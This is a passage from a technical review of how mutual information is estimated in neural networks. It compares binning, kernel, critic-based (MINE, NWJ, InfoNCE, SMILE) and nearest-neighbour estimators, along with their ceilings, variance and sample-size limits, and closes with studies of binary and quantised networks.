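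The estimate again depends heavily on σ. Yu and colleagues set it by Silverman's rule, a formula from density estimation: σ = h · n^(−1/(4+d)), where n is the batch size, d is the number of dimensions and h is a constant chosen by the researcher. They used h = 5 for the layers' activations. *On the Information Plane of Autoencoders* (2020), a study of networks that learn to reproduce their own input, objects that under this rule the estimate rises with the number of dimensions and changes when the layer is linearly transformed, though such a transformation cannot change Shannon mutual information. *Information flows of diverse autoencoders* (2021) is more favourable to such rules, because σ grows with the number of dimensions and so compensates for it.

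The compensation is far too small, because Silverman's σ levels off at h as d increases, while the typical distance between two points keeps growing like the square root of d. For a layer whose units each have variance 1, with Yu and colleagues' settings and their version of the kernel, which divides by 2σ², two points at the typical distance have a similarity of 0.76 in one dimension, 0.45 in ten and 0.01 in a hundred. At a hundred dimensions, the matrix is close to that of N separate points, and its entropy is close to log N.

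Convolutional layers cause a similar problem. Each filter in such a layer outputs a small image, and Yu and colleagues multiply the similarity matrices of all the filters together. If two input images have a similarity of 0.9 in each of 256 filters, the product is about 10⁻¹². Wickstrøm and colleagues avoid the numerical trouble with such small products by using a single kernel for the whole layer. They also prove that this kernel gives the same entropy as the product when all the filters share one σ, so it would saturate in the same way if σ were unchanged.

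They address this by choosing σ separately for each layer, taking the value whose similarity matrix best matches an ideal label matrix, where two images have similarity 1 if they share a class and 0 otherwise. They search between 0.1 and 10 times the average distance between the images in a batch, so rescaling a layer rescales the search range too. This resolves the objection about scale, but the estimate of information about the *input* now depends on the labels. When a layer separates the ten digits into tight clusters, the matching σ gives a matrix with ten eigenvalues of 1/10, and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The estimated I(X;T) cannot exceed that, however much the layer retains about individual images. The method also can't be used without labels, as with autoencoders.

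### Shrinking and clustering

The estimates change with the geometry of the activation vectors. Goldfeld and colleagues showed this most directly in the noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, with noise level β = 0.005. Its fifth layer has three units, so they could plot every activation vector as a point in a cube. The information in that layer grew until about epoch 28, when the points began to move apart along a curve. From about epoch 80 the points began to cluster and the information fell, then fell further as the tanh units saturated and pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube.

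They then trained the same network with a penalty that keeps the weight vectors close to perpendicular and of unit length. Most units no longer saturated, no tight clusters formed in the later stages, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. Clusters can also form without saturation. A version with no activation function also lost information, as its layers projected the points into fewer dimensions and several clusters formed.

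For each noisy network they also computed the entropy of the binned activations, using bins of width 10β. The values differed from the mutual information, but the two curves rose and fell together. This is the main evidence for reading binned estimates as a measure of clustering in ordinary deterministic networks, where the true mutual information can't serve as a check. This evidence comes from small networks, most with layers of ten units or fewer.

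In wide layers, the binned estimate can fail to detect clear clustering. In the MNIST convolutional network, the 10,000 images stayed in separate cells throughout training. Yet after a single epoch, distances between images of the same digit had separated from distances between images of different digits in the last two layers. When Goldfeld and colleagues binned the units of the third layer one at a time, the entropy of most units declined during training. The average decline was at least 0.002 nats per epoch at every bin size they tried, or roughly a quarter of a nat over the 128 epochs. A flat curve at log N therefore doesn't show that the points have stayed in place.

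Geiger accepts the geometric explanation but adds a second cause, shrinking. With a fixed bin width, the estimate falls when points gather into clusters, and also when the whole cloud of points contracts. Halving network A's activations contracts the cloud without making it more clustered, because the two pairs are still 25 times as far apart as the neighbours within each pair. In Geiger's account, activation functions with limits at both ends, such as tanh, encourage clustering, while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, encourages shrinking. To separate the two causes, a researcher can scale the kernel width with the size of the activations. If the estimate still falls, shrinking cannot be the reason.

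The same reading covers information about the label. Geiger illustrates it with 512 inputs in four equally common classes:

- With bins wider than the spacing within a class but narrower than the spacing between classes, the estimated information about the input is small and the information about the label is the full 2 bits.
- With bins so wide that most of the points share one, both estimates are close to 0.
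- With very narrow bins, the estimate for the input approaches 9 bits, which is log₂ 512, and the label estimate stays near 2.

A layer that pulls each class into its own cluster therefore produces both the fitting phase and the compression phase. Geiger concludes that the information plane remains useful as a two-number summary of a layer's geometry at each epoch. When comparing models, however, a fixed bin or kernel width will give a lower mutual information estimate to the model with smaller activations, even if that model has lost no information.

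### Estimates that break the data processing inequality

Because the estimate depends on bin width and activation scale, a later layer can score higher than an earlier one. If the first layer outputs network A's activations halved and the second layer doubles them, the estimate at bin width 0.5 rises from 0 bits to 1 bit.

Schiemer and Ye's violation of the data processing inequality arose where the layer width grew from two units to twelve, in a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units. With 30 bins per unit, for example, two units have 900 cells, which caps the estimate at 9.8 bits. Twelve units have about 5 × 10¹⁷ cells, so the size of the dataset sets the cap.

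The data processing inequality still holds for the true layers, but it doesn't apply to the binned ones, because the network computes its second layer from the exact activations of the first, not from the bin numbers. Information that binning hides in the first layer can therefore reappear in the second. Saxe and colleagues make the same point about noise added for the analysis. The inequality would apply to the noisy layers T₁ and T₂ only if the network computed T₂ from the noisy T₁, and it doesn't.

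Some researchers use the inequality to check their estimates. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat compliance as a sign of a good estimator. They report that theirs complied for every layer of a fully connected network and for all but one layer of VGG16, a much larger convolutional network. Yu and colleagues found that the inequality held in most cases. A violation proves that at least some of the estimates are wrong, but compliance is only weak evidence that they are accurate. An estimator that gave log N for every layer would always comply, and so would binning in any network whose layers get narrow enough quickly enough.

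The inequality also requires a layer to carry at least as much information about the input as about the label. Geiger notes that Wickstrøm and colleagues' results violate it in the output layer of both their small convolutional network and VGG16, and attributes such violations to non-comparable estimators. The kernel width was 8 for the inputs and 0.1 for the labels, so the two axes of the same information plane used different scales.

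## Estimates from trained critics: bounds, ceilings and variance

Binning and kernel methods depend on a width the researcher chooses. Since about 2018, many researchers have instead trained a critic, a small neural network that takes an input x and an activation vector t and returns a score f(x,t). Training raises the scores of true pairs, in which t is the layer's response to x, and lowers the scores of mismatched pairs, made by shuffling the activation vectors among the inputs. If T held no information about X, no critic could separate the two kinds of pair, so the degree of separation is evidence about I(X;T).

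### From scores to a lower bound

An inequality proved by the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan (DV for short) converts the scores into nats:

I(X;T) ≥ E_true[f] − log E_mis[eᶠ]

E_true is the average over true pairs and E_mis is the average over mismatched pairs. The inequality holds for any scores. Multiplying the probability of each mismatched pair by eᶠ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the critic's estimate of the distribution of true pairs. I(X;T) minus the right-hand side is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and this estimate, and a divergence is never negative. The two sides are equal when f is the logarithm of the ratio p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t)), plus any constant.

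In the cat-and-dog table, the true mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and half of all mismatched pairs are combinations that can occur. A critic that scores possible combinations 1 and impossible ones 0 gives a bound of 1 − log(½e + ½) = 0.38 nats. Raising the score for possible combinations to 3 gives 0.64. Better critics come closer to 0.69 from below, so training a critic means searching for the scores that make the bound as high as possible.

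MINE, which Mohamed Ishmael Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this search with batches of samples in place of the true averages. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that the estimate is then no longer a lower bound, and it isn't an upper bound either. The logarithm of a batch average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average, so subtracting it pushes the estimate up.

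NWJ, named after XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan, gets rid of the logarithm:

I(X;T) ≥ E_true[f] − E_mis[eᶠ⁻¹]

For a given critic, batch estimates of this expression are unbiased, so on average they do not exceed I(X;T). But adding a constant to every score changes the NWJ value, though not the DV value, so an NWJ critic has to learn the right overall level of the scores as well as the right differences between them. The critic that scored 3 and 0, for example, gives −0.88 nats under NWJ.

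InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes a batch of K true pairs and scores each input against all K activation vectors:

Î = (1/K) Σᵢ log [ e^f(xᵢ,tᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,tⱼ) ) ]

Each term compares the score of the true match with the average score for the whole batch. Poole and colleagues first proved that the expected value is a lower bound on mutual information. The estimate varies little from batch to batch, but it has a ceiling.

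### The InfoNCE ceiling

The true match also appears in the denominator, so the fraction can never exceed K, nor the estimate log K. With K = 128 pairs, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. Two models with true values of 7 and 9 nats will both get estimates just under this ceiling.

The estimate falls short even below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that InfoNCE is a tight bound on a different quantity, a K-way version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is smaller than the mutual information for any finite K. On average, the estimate cannot exceed

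I − log( (eᴵ − 1)/K + 1 )

If the true mutual information is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 bits with K = 64. For the models with 7 and 9 nats, the limits at K = 128 are 4.74 and 4.84 nats, so a real difference of 2 nats shrinks to about 0.1 nats.

Raising K to 8,103 lifts the ceiling to 9 nats, but the estimate for a model with a true value of 9 would still be at least 0.69 nats too low. The larger batch also takes more computation. A joint critic, which takes x and t together, would have to score about 66 million pairs per batch. A separable critic, which turns x and t into two vectors and takes their dot product, needs only 2K (about 16,000) passes through a network.

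Poole and colleagues tried a compromise, a family of bounds that runs from NWJ to InfoNCE. The ceiling is log(K/α), so with K = 64, lowering α from 1 to 0.01 raises it from 4.16 to 8.76 nats. The bound with α = 0.01 gave the best estimates on the harder of their two test problems, in which a cubic function distorted one of two correlated Gaussian variables. None of their estimators had both low bias and low variance when the true value was large and the batch small. The researchers drew fresh data at every step, so overfitting did not affect their results.

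Ryu and colleagues changed the training task instead. InfoNCE trains a critic to pick the true match out of a batch, which leaves the overall level of its scores undetermined. Their InfoNCE-anchor also allows for a batch with no true match, which determines the level. With batches of 64 and true values from 2 to 10 bits, it tracked the true mutual information more closely than the other critic-based estimators on Gaussian data, images and text. But using it to train an image network did not improve the representations, which reached 65.7% accuracy against 66.0% for plain InfoNCE.

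### Why MINE and NWJ become erratic

MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but their estimates can vary widely because they depend on an average over mismatched pairs. Suppose a layer gives 10,000 equally likely images 10,000 different activation vectors, so the true mutual information is 9.21 nats. The ratio p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t)) is 10,000 for a true pair and 0 for any other. Mismatched pairs are drawn at random, so one in 10,000 is a true pair on average. The expected ratio over mismatched pairs is therefore exactly 1, but it comes entirely from these rare matches.

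About 99% of batches of 128 mismatched pairs contain no accidental match. With a perfect critic, NWJ gives 10.21 nats for these batches and around −68 nats for most of the rest. Its long-run average is correct, but no single batch gives a value close to it. With the same critic, MINE gives an infinite estimate for any batch without an accidental match, because it subtracts the logarithm of zero.

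*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that this holds in general. The variance of the ratio over mismatched pairs equals the ratio's average over true pairs, minus 1. That average is at least eᴵ, because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. With n mismatched pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimate is therefore at least (eᴵ − 1)/n, even if the critic is perfect. The same lower bound applies to MINE in the limit of large n. Keeping the variance steady as the true mutual information rises from 4 to 9 nats would require batches about 150 times as large.

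For batches of 128, the formulas of Ryu and colleagues and of Song and Ermon give these limits, in nats:

| True I(X;T) | Highest average InfoNCE estimate | Lowest standard deviation of NWJ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3.65 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 4.74 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 4.84 | 8.0 |

The noise also makes training unstable when the batch is too small. *ML-PWS* (2025), a study of information in experimental time series, explains that this happens because the training objective includes the average over mismatched pairs, so the variance of that average reaches the gradients.

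SMILE, Song and Ermon's remedy, clips the score to between −τ and τ when computing the average over mismatched pairs. With τ = 5, no mismatched pair can contribute more than e⁵, about 148. In one of their tests, the variance was nearly a hundred times smaller than NWJ's, with similar bias. But SMILE is not a lower bound on mutual information. In the example with 10,000 images, clipping at τ = 5 lowers the average over mismatched pairs from 1 to about 0.02, so a perfect critic gives an estimate of 13 nats instead of the correct 9.21, even with unlimited mismatched pairs.

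The DV estimator can be more stable on real data than Song and Ermon's theorem suggests. Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, found that it was stable on images and text even when the true mutual information was large. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes a perfect critic, and an imperfect critic can have a smaller variance with a looser bound.

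### Self-consistency tests

For real images nobody knows the true value, so Song and Ermon checked whether estimates at least obey the rules that mutual information obeys. They argued that an estimator that is wrong by a constant factor would still be useful for many purposes. X was an image from MNIST or from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Y was the same image with only its top rows visible. They ran three tests:

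- **Independence.** With no rows visible, the estimate should be zero, and it should not fall as more rows appear.
- **Data processing.** Adding a second copy of X, and a copy of Y with a few more rows hidden, adds no information. The estimate should stay the same.
- **Additivity.** Two independent images, each with its own visible rows, should give twice the estimate for one.

The critic-based estimators passed the first test. InfoNCE and SMILE also passed the second, while MINE did poorly on MNIST. All of them failed the additivity test unless very few rows were visible, and the ratio fell from 2 towards 1 as more rows appeared. For InfoNCE, the ceiling alone could cause this, since an estimate already near log K for one image cannot double. An estimator that modelled the probability densities directly passed the additivity test almost perfectly but failed the other two, so no estimator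 passed all three.

Later researchers continued to use these tests. *DEMI* (2020) reran them on MNIST, where InfoNCE behaved best overall and SMILE without clipping was the outlier on the data-processing test. *MIST* (2025) applies them to a network trained with supervision to estimate mutual information. Passing the tests is necessary but far from sufficient, and much of the recent work instead uses data whose mutual information is known. One such benchmark, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), compares MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE with nearest-neighbour methods and diffusion-based estimators, and finds that each class performs best in some settings.

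### A protocol for finite data

With a fixed dataset, the critic can also memorise its training pairs. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, studied this with artificial data in which ten hidden variables carry 4 bits of shared information. Fixed random networks turn the hidden variables into 500 numbers for X and 500 for Y. During training, the estimate on the training data rose past 4 bits with no visible change as it passed the true value. The estimate on held-out data rose at first and then collapsed.

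Under Abdelaleem and colleagues' stopping rule, the researcher computes the estimate on a held-out batch after each epoch, then reports the *training* estimate from the epoch where the held-out estimate peaks. They compare training time to a kernel width. A critic that stops early has learned only coarse structure and gives too low an estimate, while one that trains too long picks up accidental detail and gives too high an estimate.

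Reporting a training value is unusual in machine learning, but the paper argues that the held-out estimate tends to be too low, because a critic fitted to the training pairs scores the held-out pairs no better than a critic fitted to those held-out pairs would. This argument assumes that the trained critic is already close to the best possible one. The paper says that no general proof exists without strong assumptions like this, and the support for reporting the training value comes mainly from experiments where the true mutual information is known.

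The rest of the protocol works like this:

1. Start with InfoNCE and a separable critic. If the estimate levels off near log K, increase the batch or switch to SMILE. If InfoNCE and SMILE disagree substantially, use SMILE with a probabilistic critic.
2. Increase the length of the critic's two internal vectors, starting from 1, until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10. Estimate the information separately in each part and average the results for each γ.
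4. Plot the averages against γ. Each part has N/γ samples, so γ = 0 corresponds to infinite data. If the points lie on a line, extend it to γ = 0 and report that value with its error interval.
5. To test for curvature, fit a quadratic and divide the size of its γ² coefficient by that of its γ coefficient. If the result is above 0.1, drop the largest γ and try again. If only about five values of γ remain, report that the estimate is unreliable.

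A probabilistic critic maps x and y each to a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector, then draws a random point from each distribution. A mild penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard Gaussian, which makes individual pairs harder to memorise. When Abdelaleem and colleagues raised the true mutual information to 8 bits, InfoNCE stopped near 7 bits, its ceiling for batches of 128, and SMILE increasingly overestimated the value as the sample grew. SMILE with a probabilistic critic stayed accurate from about 100 samples upwards.

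When the true mutual information was 4 bits, the full protocol estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits from 16,384. The larger sample gave the worse estimate, and its interval excludes the true value. InfoNCE's bias probably accounts for part of this error. By Ryu and colleagues' formula, batches of 128 limit the average estimate to 3.84 bits when the true value is 4. Extrapolating to infinite data doesn't remove this bias, because the batch size stays at 128 however large the dataset is.

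The checks can also miss a bad critic. One benchmark problem twists Gaussian variables into a spiral and has a true mutual information of 1.02 nats. A critic with 16 units per hidden layer gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats, and its fit passed the curvature test, although Abdelaleem and colleagues describe that test as the way to catch critics that are too small. With 256 units, the estimate was 0.99 ± 0.05 nats. They applied the same workflow to another estimator, f-DIME, and got 1.14 ± 0.15 bits when the true value was 4 bits, again with a passing score. They then added a second check for points that fall systematically below the fitted line.

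The good results also depend on the number of hidden variables being small. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden variables, the critics recovered only part of the information, even with around 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden variables, the estimate was unreliable at every sample size they tried.

### Frozen and freshly trained critics on photographs

Their CIFAR experiments show how much a critic's earlier training matters. X and Y were different photographs of the same class, each with its own random distortions, so the class was the only thing they systematically shared. The mutual information between X and Y is therefore at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

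In one version, the critic used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, with its pretrained weights frozen. Only a small two-layer network on top of it learned from the data. As the sample size grew, the estimates quickly settled at about 3 bits for CIFAR-10 and 4 bits for CIFAR-100. In the other version, ResNet-20 started from random weights and trained together with the rest of the critic. These estimates were still rising at the largest sample size, which the paper gives as about 100,000 in its main text and 50,000 in its appendix.

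Abdelaleem and colleagues interpret the frozen values as a ceiling that the other curves would eventually reach. The curves do approach those values, but the plateau shows only that the estimate is stable. The frozen critic measures information between two sets of ResNet-20 features, and by the data processing inequality this cannot exceed the information between the images themselves. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the low figure for CIFAR-100 to similar-looking classes. InfoNCE probably lowers it too, since with batches of 128 the average estimate could not exceed 5.8 bits even if all hundred classes were perfectly distinct.

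The freshly trained critic is more worrying when comparing models. If an estimate is still rising with sample size, a difference between two models may only mean that the critic learns faster from one of them.

### Architecture, batch size, stopping rule and seed

Four settings besides the data therefore affect a critic's estimate, the first being the critic's architecture. Poole and colleagues found that joint critics did better than separable ones for NWJ on Gaussian data, while InfoNCE was less sensitive to the choice. Lee and Rhee found joint critics reliable on every kind of data they tried. Separable critics worked well on images and text but often had high variance on Gaussian data. Bilinear critics, which combine x and t through a single matrix, were notably inaccurate on images and text.

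The critic's architecture matters even more in an ordinary deterministic network, where the true I(X;T) is typically the same for every layer. A gap between two layers' estimates then reflects how easily the critic can match inputs to activations in each layer, along with noise from training.

Batch size sets the InfoNCE ceiling. Poole and colleagues trained with batches of 64 and Abdelaleem and colleagues with 128, so saturated estimates from the two studies would differ by 1 bit (0.69 nats) even for the same network. The stopping rule can matter more. In Abdelaleem and colleagues' runs with a true value of 4 bits, the InfoNCE training estimate started below 4 bits and climbed to its ceiling of 7, so a researcher who stopped at a fixed epoch could have reported almost any value in between, depending on the epoch.

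The random seed sets the critic's starting weights and the order of the data. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the spread between repeated estimates was about the same for large and small subsets, and they suspect that it comes mostly from initialisation and training. If so, collecting more data will not shrink the spread, and a single run cannot reveal its size. Fixing the seed may not make estimates repeatable. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026) reports a measurement on a protein language model that gave −0.064 in one run and 0.623 in another, with the same code, data and seed.

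## Sample size, dimension and tests with a known answer

Like InfoNCE, the plug-in estimate has a ceiling, which depends on the number of samples.

### Where the plug-in estimate stops

Suppose a layer has D binary units that behave like D independent fair coins. All 2ᴰ activation patterns are equally likely, so the true entropy is D bits. For a researcher who feeds in 1,000 inputs and counts the patterns, the plug-in estimate averages:

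| Units (D) | Possible patterns | True entropy | Average estimate from 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 bits | 4.98 bits |
| 7 | 128 | 7 bits | 6.91 bits |
| 8 | 256 | 8 bits | 7.80 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 9.16 bits |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12 bits | 9.73 bits |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 9.96 bits |

The estimate starts to fall below the true value at 7 or 8 units and stops rising just below 9.97 bits, which is log₂ 1,000. The formula reaches that maximum when all 1,000 samples have different patterns, because each pattern then has an observed frequency of 1/1,000. With 20 units, nearly all the samples have different patterns, so the estimate would hardly change if the layer had 200. Nothnagel and Geiger ran this test on 20 sets of samples, and again with biased coins that come up 1 with probability 0.7 or 0.9. The estimates started to fall below the true value at about the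 same width each time.

The smaller errors below the ceiling arise instead because even fair coins produce some patterns more often than others in a finite sample, which makes the estimated entropy too low. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2014) puts this shortfall at about (S − 1)/(2N) nats when the number of samples N is much larger than the number of possible patterns S. For 7 units and 1,000 samples, that is 0.06 nats, or 0.09 bits.

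The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back, using the number of distinct patterns in the sample in place of S. For 7 units it brings the average estimate to 7.00 bits. For 20 units it can add at most half a nat, because a sample of 1,000 cannot contain more than 1,000 distinct patterns. This brings the estimate to about 10.7 bits, still far below the true value of 20.

So an estimate of log N can mean two things. If the N examples are the whole population, log N is the true mutual information between the input and any layer that gives each example a distinct representation. If they are a sample from a larger population, the estimate may only have reached the limit set by the sample size. With 10,000 images, the curve stays flat at 13.3 bits in both cases.

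### Why no method can guarantee a large value

Some estimators can do better than counting, but requiring a guarantee limits how large an estimate they can return. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. The bound must hold at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that with 50 or more samples, such a procedure returns at most 2·ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, whatever the true distribution.

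For 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats. To certify 100 nats, a researcher would need about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The proof works by building an impostor. Take a distribution with an enormous number of possible values.

1. Keep the most probable values as they are, up to a constant multiple of N².
2. Replace all the remaining values with an equally long list of new ones, each equally likely, with the same total probability.
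3. Draw N samples. Under either distribution, a sample this small will almost never contain the same rare value twice, so the two samples look alike.
4. The impostor has only a constant multiple of N² values, so its entropy, and therefore any mutual information it can have, is at most 2·ln N plus a constant.

A procedure that is correct for the impostor distribution must return a number below that limit. Since it cannot distinguish the impostor from the real distribution, it returns an equally small number for both.

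An estimate can exceed log N and still be accurate. The theorem only rules out a guarantee for such an estimate when the procedure assumes nothing about the distribution. A researcher who assumes that the data are Gaussian can compute a large mutual information from the correlations alone. To get around their own result, McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one model to a variable and another to the same variable given its partner, then subtracting the second entropy from the first. The difference can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

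They also found a mistake in the original MINE paper, which claimed that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate, high-confidence estimate. The proof misapplied a standard inequality, and in the corrected version the required number of samples grows exponentially.

### Nearest neighbours and strong dependence

The most popular estimator for continuous data before critics came along uses neither bins nor a trained network. Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published it in 2004, and researchers call it KSG. It measures how crowded the data are around each point:

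1. For each sample (x, y), find its k nearest neighbours, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y.
2. Draw the smallest rectangle, centred on the sample, that contains those neighbours.
3. Count the samples whose x value falls within the rectangle's width, whatever their y value. Call this n_x. Count n_y the same way.
4. Compute Î = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − 1/k − average[ψ(n_x) + ψ(n_y)].

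The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If x and y are independent, the rectangle has to be wide to contain k neighbours, so many other samples fall within its x range or its y range. This makes the counts large and the estimate near zero. If y follows x closely, the samples with a similar x also have a similar y, so both counts shrink towards k.

KSG's neighbor counts in the marginal spaces cannot fall below k, so its estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k. With 10,000 samples, this limit is 8.8 nats for k = 1, 7.5 nats for k = 5 and 6.2 nats for k = 20, so the choice of k alone can change the largest possible estimate by more than 2 nats.

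Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, turned this ceiling into a requirement on the sample. For two one-dimensional variables with true mutual information I, a KSG estimate within ε nats of the truth needs at least

N ≥ C·e^(I−ε) + 1

samples, where C lies between 0.37 and 1 depending on k. Their example is Y = X + ηU, where X and U are uniform between 0 and 1 and η is small. The mutual information is about log(1/η). With η equal to one millionth it is 13.8 nats, and getting within 0.1 nats takes at least 900,000 samples when k = 1. In their simulations KSG needed even more than the formula requires, and the number grew at the same exponential rate.

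"Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables" (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2015) traces the KSG estimator's underestimation to its assumption that samples are spread evenly inside the rectangle around each point's nearest neighbours. When y follows x closely, the samples lie along a thin diagonal line and most of the rectangle is empty. The paper's correction fits a smaller, tilted rectangle to the neighbours and adjusts the estimate by the ratio of the two areas. With 5,000 samples, the KSG estimate levelled off as the noise shrank, while the corrected estimate kept rising. The correction assumes that the relationship is close to a straight line within each small neighbourhood.

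*Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves that KSG is consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as the sample grows. The two results are compatible because convergence can be arbitrarily slow when the dependence is strong. In a deterministic network the dependence is as strong as possible, because X determines T exactly, as if η were zero. With continuous inputs, the KSG estimate therefore has no finite value to converge to.

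### 375 binary networks

Binary networks avoid that last problem, because a layer of D binary units can carry at most D bits and a plug-in estimate needs no bins. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 of these networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, and varied the strength of weight decay for each design. They used Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 12-bit inputs, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Only the fully connected hidden layers had binary units, and the weights stayed at full precision.

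#### How wide a layer can be

Nothnagel and Geiger first worked out which layers they could measure. According to Wu and Yang's analysis, the plug-in estimate for S possible patterns matches the best possible estimator, up to a constant factor, only if the sample size N is at least of the order of S²/log²S. Ten binary units have 1,024 possible patterns, so with base-2 logarithms this is 1,024²/10², or about 10,500. They conclude that the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 are enough for layers of up to ten units. The roughly 800 validation examples they used for the twelve-digit data are enough for layers of up to seven.

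This threshold marks the point where the plug-in estimate stops being rate-optimal. Beyond it, some other estimator has a worst-case error that shrinks faster as the sample grows. The plug-in estimate itself breaks down only when N is no larger than the order of S, which for 10,000 samples is around 13 units. In between it gets gradually worse. If all patterns are equally likely, 10,000 samples give these averages:

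- 10 units: 9.93 bits
- 12 units: 11.67 bits
- 13 units: 12.3 bits
- 20 units: 13.3 bits, which is the ceiling

The limit of ten units is also approximate, because Wu and Yang's rule leaves out constant factors. The same calculation with natural logarithms instead of base 2 gives nine units. The limit is a sensible safety margin, but an estimate for a layer of 11 or 12 units isn't worthless just because the layer is over the limit.

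A better estimator only slightly increases the number of units we can handle. Wu and Yang show that any method needs at least on the order of S/log S samples, where S is the number of possible states, and each added binary unit doubles S.

#### What happened to the information

Most of the networks lost information during training. Nothnagel and Geiger found that in the large majority of cases the estimate fell by at least 25% from its peak to its average over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs. In one MNIST network, the estimate for the ten-unit last hidden layer ended only slightly above 3.32 bits (log₂ 10). The layer had mostly settled on ten patterns, one for each digit.

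Other networks behaved differently. In a small FashionMNIST network, the estimate for the last layer fell, then rose again towards that of the layer before it. A layer can match the previous layer's information only if it keeps every pattern separate, so the last layer was becoming redundant. In a CIFAR-10 network, information about the input fell before information about the label had risen much, the reverse of the order Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described.

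In the training runs of binary networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, information about the input was highest at the first epoch. Binned estimates for ordinary networks usually start low and rise. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest the difference comes from the starting weights. Small random weights give a binary unit a random pattern of zeros and ones, but they give an ordinary unit small activations, which all fall into a few bins. If that is right, the early rise on many published information planes comes partly from the bin width.

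#### Information and accuracy

They then asked whether networks that keep less information classify better. For each design they took the final information estimate and the final accuracy of every trained network and computed the rank correlation. It is +1 if the networks that keep more information are always the more accurate ones, and −1 if they are always the less accurate ones. These are some of the results for the last hidden layer, which has ten units in every case:

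| Data | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, 1024-20-20-20-10 | −0.76 |
| MNIST | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.57 |
| MNIST | hourglass, narrow in the middle | +0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | bottleneck, narrow before the last layer | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with different layer widths | +0.49 |

Across all 19 combinations of network and layer, 12 correlations were positive and 7 were negative. All the positive ones and 4 of the negative ones were statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, changing the widths of the two layers before the last alone reversed the sign of the correlation.

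Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information either because it discards irrelevant detail or because the network is learning too little to keep what matters. Heavy weight decay can push a network from the first case into the second, so the sign of the correlation depends partly on which weight decay strengths the researcher tries. They did not expect stronger weight decay to increase the information in the last layer of the fully connected MNIST network while accuracy fell, and they leave this to future work.

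This is the cleanest evidence so far on whether mutual information predicts model quality, because the true value is finite and all the layer widths, except two in the twelve-digit networks, are within the range reported as reliable. Lower mutual information did not reliably go with a better model, even among networks of a single design.

### The argument over quantised networks

Nothnagel and Geiger also use their width limit to criticise earlier work, including that of Lorenzen and colleagues, who reported exact mutual information values for quantised networks. During training, these networks round their activations to levels evenly spaced between the layer's smallest and largest activation in that epoch. Only the backward pass, which adjusts the weights, uses full precision.

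Lorenzen and colleagues used this set-up to repeat Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment with both tanh and ReLU units. Information about the label rose early in training in every layer. Information about the input later fell in the output layer in all their experiments, but among the hidden layers it fell only in the last one, and only with tanh. They concluded that binning had not created the compression phase in the original experiment, and that Saxe and colleagues were also right that some networks don't have one.

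Nothnagel and Geiger object that there were far too few samples. A layer of eight units with 8 bits each has 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) possible patterns, and their rule would require about 10³⁵ samples. They concede that a layer may use only a small fraction of its patterns, but nobody knows that fraction in advance. They add that estimates close to log N in the early epochs are a sign of saturation.

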